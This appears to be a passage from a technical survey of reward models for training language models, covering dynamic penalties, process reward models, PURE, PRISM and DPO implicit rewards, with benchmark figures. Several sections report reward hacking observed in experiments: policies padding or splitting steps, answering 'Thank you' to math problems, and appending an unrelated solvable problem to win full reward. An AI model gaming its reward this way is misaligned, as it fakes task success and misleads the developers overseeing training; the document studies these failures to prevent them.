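On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, R2M raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's length-controlled win rate to 34.5%, from 28.4% with RLOO, a baseline that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. On summarisation, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Updating only the scoring layer, without the internal states, gave 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the internal states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the states evidently carry useful information.

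It is less clear whether R2M prevents overoptimisation. If the reward model overrates answers that open with "Okay", such an answer can become the preferred example in the next update, which strengthens the mistake. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, so the self-generated labels did not make the reward model worse overall. But those pairs came from an existing dataset. A more direct test would collect independent judgements of the policy's answers late in training and use them to compare R2M with the fixed reward model.

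### Penalties that change as exploits appear

Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model fixed and add penalties for the habits it encourages. Every five training steps in their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for repeated patterns among the answers that training is reinforcing and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and the reward becomes

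reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

Dynalize removes a penalty when no sampled answer triggers it any more. It writes new penalties in the background without delaying training, but checking every answer adds computation.

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each task and measured quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories. The last column gives the average reward model score over the final quarter of training, before penalties.

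| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties led to better answers with lower reward model scores, and reduced the late decline but didn't eliminate it. The same language model wrote the counselling penalties and judged MindEval, which could favour Dynalize, but the final gap was slightly larger when a different model, Kimi K3, judged.

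A penalty works only while some answers in a group still avoid the behaviour. If every answer triggers it, the penalty cancels out, like a prompt offset. For example, if all 16 answers to a prompt open with "Okay", penalising that opening does not train the model to drop it.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether they could use the exploits they had found to fix the reward model. They made about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred answer triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. They then trained a new reward model and a new counselling policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, and the policy's new exploits were mostly different from the old ones. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on the test set, 78.48% before and 78.61% after, so test accuracy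 did not indicate that the new model could still be exploited.

This result comes from only one round of retraining, with labels from language models, so it doesn't show that further rounds would fail. Together with the plateau that Wolf and colleagues found, it suggests that a developer should keep checking the policy's answers after each retraining.

Dynalize is also poorly suited to catching rare faults. It accepts a new penalty only if the pattern appears in answers to at least two of the 16 prompts it samples. If a counselling policy gave dangerous advice in one reply in 1,000, independently of the prompt, the fault would have only about a 2% chance of meeting that condition at any point in the 200 steps.

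## Process reward models used for search and as training rewards

Developers use the step scores of a process reward model (PRM) to find the first error in a solution, rank finished solutions, guide a search through unfinished ones, and reward a policy during reinforcement learning. The score has to measure different things for different uses.

Suppose a policy solves an algebra problem half the time. In one attempt, it restates the problem, finds a helpful substitution, and then makes a sign error. It later detects such errors about half the time.

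| Step | Is the step correct? | Chance of success from here | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finds the substitution | Yes | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Makes a sign error | No | 0.4 | −0.4 |

A PRM could learn to predict whether a step is correct, the chance of success after that step, or the change in that chance, which measures progress. Correctness is the same for every policy, but the chance of success is a value, so it depends on the policy that writes the rest of the solution.

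### Which meaning suits which use

Finding the first error in a solution requires judging whether each step is correct. A step's value, meaning the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, is a poor substitute because it also depends on how hard the problem is. That chance is 0.4 after the sign error, but it might be 0.1 after a correct first step on a harder problem.

The right score for ranking finished solutions depends on what the developer wants. If only the answer matters, the natural choice is the value at the last step, because nothing remains to be written and this value is the probability that the answer is right. If the reasoning must also be sound, perhaps because a student will read it, the developer needs to know whether every step is correct.

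A search has to choose which unfinished solutions to spend more computation on, so it needs the value of each one under the policy that will continue it. Scoring by correctness would give the restatement and the substitution the same score. Ideally, the value also accounts for how the search will guide later steps, as in token-level guidance.

Reinforcement learning should reward progress, meaning the steps that improved the solution. Rewarding correctness can also work, but only if the policy can't raise its total reward by changing the number of steps.

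### What labels from rollouts measure

Human labels for steps are expensive, so many developers estimate them by sampling several completions after a step and counting how many reach the right answer. This count measures the step's value, but developers often treat it as a label for correctness. One common rule labels a step correct if any of eight completions succeeds. The sign error leaves each completion a 0.4 chance of success, so this rule would label it correct 98% of the time.

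In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group compared PRMs trained on labels from three sources. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. They also had each PRM pick the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics datasets.

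| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The rollouts and the judge labelled the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them comes from the labels. The human labels come from PRM800K, an older public dataset with different solutions.

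The order reverses in the last column, but the differences there are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 barely distinguishes PRMs that differ greatly in how well they find errors.

One reason is that policies often reach right answers by faulty steps. The team checked solutions with right answers by hand and found errors in a substantial share of them, especially on harder problems. Best-of-n counts such a solution as a success, so a PRM scores worse if it marks the solution down. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. The PRM trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of them, averaged over the benchmark's four parts, compared with 13.9% for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, a public PRM trained on rollouts.

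Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who choose PRMs by their best-of-n results end up with models that mostly score the answer. Four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

The meaning of the scores also determines how to combine them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is sound. Multiplying values has no such justification. Suppose solution A starts badly but works out, with values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.95, while solution B starts well but goes wrong, with values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. A's answer is far more likely to be right, but B has the higher product (0.147 to 0.076) and the higher minimum. In the team's tests, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum worked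 best for the others. The best-of-8 results in the table all used the product, so they probably understate how well PRMs trained on rollout labels can pick answers.

To fix this, the team kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a PRM trained on that portion found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on data filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%.

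Repeated checking by a language model can replace some of the human labels. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. A PRM trained on these labels reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 63.9 for labels from a single check. Labels from a model that could see the right answer gave 66.4. *ScalePRM* attributes the shortfall from 67.5 to bias, because a checker that knows the answer excuses bad steps in solutions that end well. But these labels were still better than those from a single check without the answer, so any such bias did not outweigh the benefit of seeing it.

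*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM without any step labels. The PRM predicts the probability of an error in each prefix, and training compares a combination of these predictions with whether the final answer was wrong. Using only the highest prediction, on the grounds that one error spoils a solution, turned the PRM into an outcome model. It learned to make a meaningful prediction only at the last prefix, which contains the whole solution. Jia and colleagues instead use a weighted average that favors the highest predictions while giving every prefix some weight. Their method still treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors, though the Qwen team's manual checks found errors in some such solutions.

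### Why adding up step scores fails

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the sum of rewards. Suppose a policy can write a solution in ten steps that each score 0.9, or in three that each score 0.95.

| Way of combining | Ten steps at 0.9 | Three steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 2.85 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The sum favours the longer solution by a wide margin, although each of its steps is more doubtful. The policy can raise its reward by padding its solutions when scores are positive, or by stopping early when most are negative.

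Rewarding progress avoids both problems. Let V₀ be the value before the first step and V₁ to V_T the values after each step. If every step earns the change in value, the rewards add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_(T−1)) = V_T − V₀.

The sum telescopes, meaning that the intermediate values cancel. In the algebra example, 0 + 0.3 − 0.4 equals 0.4 − 0.5. A padding step that leaves the value unchanged adds no reward. If the policy makes the sign error and then corrects it, the value falls by 0.4 and rises again by 0.4, so the two steps together add no reward either. V₀ is the same for every solution to a problem, so it cancels when those solutions are compared, as a prompt offset does.

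The cancellation holds even if the PRM's intermediate values are wrong, as long as the PRM stays fixed during the solution. It does not remove errors in the last value, V_T, so a developer who can check the answer should use the actual result instead. The cancellation is also easy to break. For example, if the training code sets negative rewards to zero, the policy gains a reward of 0.4 each time it makes the sign error and fixes it.

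### PURE and the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K to judge correctness, with negative scores for wrong reasoning steps, and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

The main problem here, more than padding, was that the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Steps that planned the solution tended to score well, while steps that carried it out sometimes contained errors and scored badly.

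Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, the first three each get a return of −0.5, because the third is the worst step and the first two lead up to it. The fourth gets 0, since it can't raise the minimum. To implement this without changing the rest of the algorithm, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights summing to one. A small T, such as the 0.1 used in the experiments, gives nearly all the weight to the worst step.

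| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Checked answers only | 48.3% |
| PRM only, minimum | 49.3% |
| PRM, with checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

With the minimum, training on the PRM's rewards matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30% of the steps. The mixed reward's lead is less certain than it looks, because one small benchmark, AMC23, contributed 4.5 of its 5.0 points over checked answers alone, and the team reported the best checkpoint from each run. However, the mixed reward also came first with two other base models.

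Training on the PRM alone still failed at around step 270. The policy began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the PRM scored these answers highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM processing text from left to right, which prevents it from detecting that nothing will follow. A PRM that scores correctness also has no basis for penalising a missing solution, because "Thank you" contains no mathematical error, whereas an accurate value would be close to zero once the answer had ended.

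### Step inflation and step reduction

Averaging step scores seems to remove the incentive to pad, but a policy can still dilute its errors. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward of

0.4 × share of steps marked correct + 0.6 × verdict on the whole solution.

A solution with one wrong step out of 19 earns 0.379 from the first term. If the policy splits the correct steps into smaller ones, so that the solution has 39 steps in total, it earns 0.390. When all solutions in a group get the same verdict, GRPO's normalisation turns even such small differences in the share of correct steps into full-sized advantages. The average number of steps rose steadily during training. The policy used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later, when it spread simple additions over several steps.

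Another formula produced the opposite behaviour, and the policy learned to put its entire solution into one step. The formula gave each correct step 1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution, so every fully correct solution earned a total of 1. It then subtracted the average step reward across the group from every step. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with a single step and one with ten. The eleven step rewards average about 0.182, so the single-step solution ends up with 1 − 0.182, or about 0.82, while the ten-step solution ends up with 10 × (0.1 − 0.182), or about −0.82. Cheng and colleagues observed the same behaviour when they subtracted an average step reward from each step, and they fixed it by computing the average over tokens.

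In *ScalePRM*'s full comparison on six benchmarks, the most successful reward was the PRM's verdict on the whole solution alone, which the PRM gave after writing an explanation and a verdict for every step. The resulting policy averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on checked answers. The lead was about the same, 3.7 points, when averaged over 16 attempts per problem. This is good evidence that reasoning through the steps makes the PRM a better judge of the whole solution, but it isn't evidence for rewarding the steps separately.

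Policies could exploit even the PRM's final verdict before the team added format rules. The policies learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve. The PRM approved the appended solution and gave full reward, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

Using step scores more selectively did improve accuracy on a smaller set of three benchmarks, to 44.0% from 41.1% with the verdict alone. This method kept the solution's advantage only for correct steps in good solutions and incorrect steps in bad ones, and set it to zero for all other steps. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, it also led to step inflation.

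### DeepSeek's decision and later results

DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, lists PRMs among the approaches that did not work, for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

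Later experiments support much of this. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, found that training on a PRM alone shortened a policy's answers until they were meaningless strings. They say this happens because the opening steps often score below average, so training makes the whole beginning of the answer less likely, and a good later step can't make up for it. PRPO adds the outcome reward, minus its group average, to the standardised PRM score of every token. On the MATH benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% with ordinary GRPO, 64.4% with PRPO and 64.2% with PURE. The difference between PRPO and PURE is negligible.

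The definition of a step mattered far more than the choice between these methods. PRPO splits a solution into steps at the points where the next token is hardest to predict. Splitting it into equal lengths instead reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 29.8%, and splitting it at random points reduced accuracy to 2.4%. Running the PRM also increased the time per training step from 47 to 81 seconds.

Labelling looks more tractable than it did, given the results of repeated checking in *ScalePRM*. Reward hacking is still a problem when training on step scores alone, and the successful runs relied on checked answers or an overall verdict. These experiments were on mathematics and used policies with at most 7 billion parameters, so they do not test DeepSeek's judgement about large-scale training.

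### Searches that lose to plain sampling

Step scores can also guide a search without changing the policy. In step-level beam search, the policy proposes several next steps for each unfinished solution, the PRM scores them, and the system keeps only the highest-scoring few. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this with independently sampling the same number of complete solutions. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct.

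On GSM8K, PRM-guided search was more than 20 points ahead with one finished solution, behind with 16, and about 5 points behind with 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, it was nearly 30 points behind with 32. Search guided by a value model followed the same pattern and was about 20 points behind on MATH. Search had an advantage in this comparison because it generated eight candidates for every path it kept.

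Yu and colleagues traced the failed value-guided searches step by step. They called a path valid if at least one of several rollouts from it reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches, the candidates at some step included valid paths, and the value model discarded all of them. Independent sampling can't fail this way because it never discards an unfinished solution.

Coverage favours plain sampling in one respect, because it counts a correct solution among the 32 even if nobody can identify it. The loss from searching could be smaller if the system had to pick one answer using the same imperfect critic. The PRMs were also trained on rollout labels, so the experiment doesn't show how a PRM trained to judge correctness would have done.

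Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain mathematically how a critic's errors can determine the outcome of a search. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the right answer, and treat each score as the true value plus a bounded bias and normally distributed noise. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring prefix fails if any non-viable prefix scores higher than every viable one.

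For example, suppose one candidate is viable and its true value is two standard deviations of the noise above that of the doomed candidates. A single doomed candidate will outscore it about 8% of the time. The chance that at least one does is 29% with seven doomed candidates and about 40% with fifteen. Generating more candidates therefore helps only if it adds viable ones fast enough. The PRM is least dependable when the policy is weak, which is also when the search depends on it most.

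The risk also compounds with length. If a search has a 5% chance of losing its last viable prefix at each step, it has a 40% chance of losing it within ten steps and a 64% chance within twenty. Keeping several prefixes helps, because the search then loses all the viable ones only if that many doomed prefixes outscore every viable one. Few prefixes are strictly doomed, since a policy can nearly always write "that was wrong" and start again, so in practice "doomed" means that the policy rarely recovers.

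Their remedy assumes that similar prefixes have similar scoring errors, and it penalises the search for keeping prefixes that resemble each other. It chooses the set with the highest

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs, including each prefix with itself).

Suppose B is 1 and the search can keep two prefixes. Two nearly identical prefixes that score 0.9 each give 1.8 − √4 ≈ −0.2. Replacing one of them with an unrelated prefix that scores 0.6 gives 1.5 − √2 ≈ 0.09, so the search keeps the more varied pair. Joo and Klabjan report that this method improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average without retraining, and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

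### When another policy made the rollouts

A PRM trained on rollouts predicts the success of the policy that wrote them, which may not be the policy it later guides. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. If r is the PRM's score for a prefix, q₁ the chance that the rollout policy succeeds from there, and q₂ the chance that the guided policy does, then

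r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first bracket is prediction error, which more data or better training can reduce. The second is the gap between the two policies' success rates, and it would remain even if the PRM predicted q₁ perfectly. If a strong policy succeeds from a prefix 80% of the time, a weak one succeeds 40% of the time, and the PRM predicts 0.85, then 0.05 of the total error of 0.45 is prediction error and 0.40 is the gap. A PRM that predicts whether each step is correct does not have the second error, because a sign error is wrong whichever policy finishes the solution.

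The team measured both errors with a PRM for problems that include images. When the same policy generated both the training and test rollouts, errors on familiar kinds of problem were centred on zero, but errors on a geometry dataset left out of training were substantially larger. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model generated the test rollouts, the PRM overestimated that model's chances of success on average, even on a familiar kind of problem. The overestimate was greater on MathVision, an unfamiliar benchmark. The overestimate on the familiar kind of problem is fairly good evidence for the policy gap. On MathVision, ordinary prediction error could account for some of the overestimate, because the PRM was not trained on such problems.

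BayesianPRM trains several scoring heads on one model. A small network learns from held-out data how much weight to give each head for a given prefix, and an adjustment then shifts weight towards the heads that predict lower success.

| Measure, averaged over four benchmarks | Standard PRM | BayesianPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (mean squared error) | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.257 | 0.186 |
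| Best-of-16 accuracy | 55.0% | 56.5% |

Majority voting reached 54.3%, so the improvement in picking answers was modest. Lowering every score by the same amount would improve calibration but leave the ranking unchanged, which may be why calibration improved more. The adjustment also doesn't take into account the policy being guided. It suits a policy weaker than the one that generated the rollouts, but would increase the error for a stronger one that the PRM already underestimates. New rollouts from the guided policy would measure q₂ directly, but they would have to be generated again whenever the policy changes.

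### Training a PRM for its effect on the policy

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) focuses on wrong steps that a PRM approves. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because a solution usually contains many good steps before its first error. A PRM trained on such data tends to approve steps too readily. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM approved 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, another test of error detection, and rejected only 4.3% of the correct ones.

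False approvals limit the accuracy of best-of-n sampling. Suppose 20% of a policy's solutions are right, and a verifier approves all of these and 25% of the wrong ones. Then only half of the approved solutions are right, no matter how many the system samples. If the verifier instead rejects half of the right solutions but approves no wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

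Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false rejections mainly slow a search down, but their proof covers only the case with no false approvals. In the example, the ceiling would fall from 50% to 33% if a verifier that approved a quarter of the wrong solutions also rejected half of the right ones. So a developer can't ignore false rejections while some false approvals remain.

PRISM trains a process reward model (PRM) with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of next steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same prefix. About 26,000 pairs come from existing human labels. PRISM creates more by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step because it comes too early. This raises the total to about 220,000 pairs without new labels, but it also changes what the score means, because a statement that is true but premature now counts as wrong.

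PRISM training reduced the PRM's false approval rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised its false rejection rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. This was worthwhile because the PRM went from being 1.4 times as likely to approve a correct step as a wrong one to 1.9 times as likely. The trade-off between the two errors improved across a range of thresholds, which shows that PRISM did more than make the PRM stricter.

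Two training choices may limit the benefit. PRISM discards pairs in which the PRM already scores the wrong step higher, because they are hard to learn from, but these pairs contain the most serious false approvals. The Bradley-Terry loss also leaves a constant undetermined for each prefix, just as it does for each prompt. This does not affect comparisons between next steps for one prefix, but beam search compares steps that follow different prefixes. PRISM starts from a PRM trained on absolute labels, which probably keeps these constants from drifting far.

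Accuracy improved by up to 22% in guided search and up to 33% in best-of-n. Reinforcement learning results were mixed. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, once with the original PRM and once with PRISM. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 31.2% with the original PRM to 42.5% with PRISM, with smaller gains on AMC and MATH-500. It fell slightly on Minerva and OlympiadBench and stayed at zero on AIME. Apart from GSM8K, the changes amount to only a few problems on each test.

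## Policies trained with DPO and reused as reward models

A policy trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) can also serve as a reward model. Developers score an answer's quality by how much more probable it is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. They use this score to rank new answers and even to grade single tokens, although DPO trains the policy only on stored pairs of finished answers.

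### Reading a reward off a policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(ideal policy(y | x) / reference policy(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term, which comes from the normaliser Z(x), depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO keeps only the log-ratio term, called the implicit reward, and replaces the ideal policy in it with the policy being trained. If β = 0.1 and training doubles one answer's probability and halves another's, their implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, and the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 53%.

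Without Z(x), scores for different prompts are not comparable. A policy's probabilities sum to one, so training can't make every answer to a prompt more likely. If all the answers to one prompt are excellent and all the answers to another are terrible, the implicit rewards may be close to zero for both. *GIFT* (2025) points out that DPO also can't learn from single graded answers, because nobody can compute Z(x).

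### Labelling the next round of training

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward to produce more training data. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become a new preference pair. Another round of DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, with the previous policy as the reference.

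In the ideal case, training a DPO policy again on its own implicit reward adds no information about what people want. The first round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. If the second round fits the implicit reward exactly with the same β, it multiplies by the same factor again, which gives the policy that the original reward would have produced with half the KL penalty. Real training only approximates this, and it may also benefit from using the policy's own recent answers, which Chen and colleagues suspect is a main source of their gains.

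Two rounds of training on labels from its implicit reward raised the length-controlled win rate of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 12.7% to 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The reward first had to be corrected for length, because the answers it preferred were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it rejected. One round with the uncorrected labels gave a win rate of 13.3%, no better than further training on the old pairs (13.4%). Subtracting a penalty for each character, set so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths, raised the one-round win rate to 18.9%. The team saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

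### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score through an added output layer. The researchers trained both kinds on the same preferences, using three base models and three datasets, and tested them on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. Neither kind had an advantage on the held-out pairs, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, but the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments on other datasets.

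The explicit model also did better in two controlled tests, one with new kinds of prompt and one with answers from a different model. Across all five settings, three with mixed changes and these two, the implicit reward's accuracy on unfamiliar data was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. These are the results for models trained on HH-RLHF:

| Base model | Familiar data: implicit | Familiar data: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
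|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

With Gemma-7B, a developer who chose by accuracy on data like the training data would have picked the implicit reward, which was less accurate on average on the other datasets. But when Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena conversations, its implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate on two of the five other datasets.

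The difference between explicit and implicit rewards also affected the policies trained with them. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on new prompts, using either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward to label the policy's answers. Gemma-2B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Chen and colleagues report contrary evidence. On 500 pairs of their policy's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences. However, they drew the pairs from a dataset they had built by picking the answers with the highest and lowest length-corrected implicit rewards. The implicit reward was therefore tested mostly on pairs it scored far apart, an advantage the explicit model did not have, so randomly chosen pairs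 would have made a fairer test.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that implicit rewards avoid the distribution shift that affects explicit models, because they stay aligned with the policy throughout training. The implicit reward changes whenever the policy does, but its information about preferences still comes from the training pairs, and Lin's results suggest that this information transfers less well than an explicit model's.

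### Why the exact words matter

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the gap to how each kind of model learns from a pair of preferred and rejected answers. An explicit reward model scores the hidden state, the network's internal summary of the text. After an update, another answer's score rises if its hidden state resembles the preferred answer's more than the rejected one's. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so what the model learns about an answer also applies to its paraphrases.

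Training changes an implicit reward by changing the probabilities of particular tokens, which must sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy answers a question with "Yes" or "No" 30% of the time each, and with "Sure" or "Nope" 20% each. Training on "Yes" over "No" might raise "Yes" to 83% and lower "No" to 1.5%. "Sure" and "Nope" would both fall to about 7.5%, so their implicit rewards would remain equal and the model would not have learned which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and hidden states that stay fixed during training, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50%, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden states are well organised.

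In longer answers, the ranking can even reverse. Raising the probability of "agree" after "I" lowers that of "concur", while lowering the probability of "disagree" in a similar place raises that of "dissent". An answer that uses "concur" may then score below one that uses "dissent".

The team tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed, then used them to train explicit and implicit reward models from four base models. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit rewards fell to about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so their ranking had reversed. With only eight training answers, this is an extreme case, but it's the cleanest evidence for the explanation.

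A larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
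| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results fit the explanation well, since the implicit reward fell almost to chance when similar problems came from another source. The chat results fit less well, because rewording lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, narrowing the gap. Razin and colleagues would reply that the held-out answers already use different words from the training answers, which could explain why the implicit reward was behind before any rewording. That is plausible, but it means the chat experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

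The gap disappeared on held-out mathematics, where both kinds of reward were nearly perfect. The implicit reward did better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, though the team leaves the reason open. This advantage may not be general, because Lin and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, which also consists of mathematics and code, their implicit reward scored 71.7% and their explicit model scored 83.0%.

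### Rival explanations

A policy can recognise correct answers without being able to write them, because its implicit reward depends only on how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference policy. Razin and colleagues use this to refute a common explanation for the gap, which is that the same network must write good answers as well as recognise them, and writing a proof is usually harder than checking one. To score correct answers 1 point above wrong ones with β = 0.1, a policy needs to make them at most 22,000 times as likely. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion trillion attempts, the new policy will still almost never write one.

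They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. A 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the same policy did not generate any valid cycles.

Two other explanations for the gap also failed. One was that an implicit reward uses the hidden states at every token, including early ones that don't yet reflect the whole answer. But explicit reward models trained on all of those states kept their advantage. The other was that the reference policy caused the gap, but removing it from the implicit reward did not close the gap.

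### Using the log-ratio to score tokens and steps

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum of token scores,

β log(policy probability of the token / reference probability of the token).

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses this to get a process reward model from answers labelled only right or wrong. Training fits the sum of the token scores over the whole answer to the label, and the developer then reads off the score of each token or step. GenARM uses similar token scores to guide decoding.

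For the ideal policy, these scores would be exactly right, because its log-ratio for a token equals the change that the token makes to the ideal prefix score, β log E[exp(r/β)]. But real training data contain only a few answers to each problem, and the loss depends only on each answer's total score. If a correct solution should total 2, the loss is equally low whether 20 steps score 0.1 each or the phrase "Let me verify" scores 2 and everything else scores 0. Extra tokens would also change the probabilities behind the scores, so Jia and colleagues left out their usual step separator when they tested this method.

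A log-ratio also can't give the probability of success needed to predict right-or-wrong labels. If the reference policy solves a problem 90% of the time, training can raise the total probability of correct solutions by a factor of at most 1.11. With β = 0.05, the average implicit reward of the reference policy's correct solutions is then at most about 0.005, which corresponds to a predicted 50.1% chance of being right. The score can still rank solutions to that problem.

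### Updating the critic during reinforcement learning

A critic that needs only outcome labels is cheap to update, which helps with the drift that occurs under a frozen critic. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built their method PRIME around this:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them.
2. The critic scores every token by its log-ratio.
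3. The critic trains on the same answers and their checked results.
4. The policy trains on the token scores together with the checked results.

After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when it trained on checked results alone.

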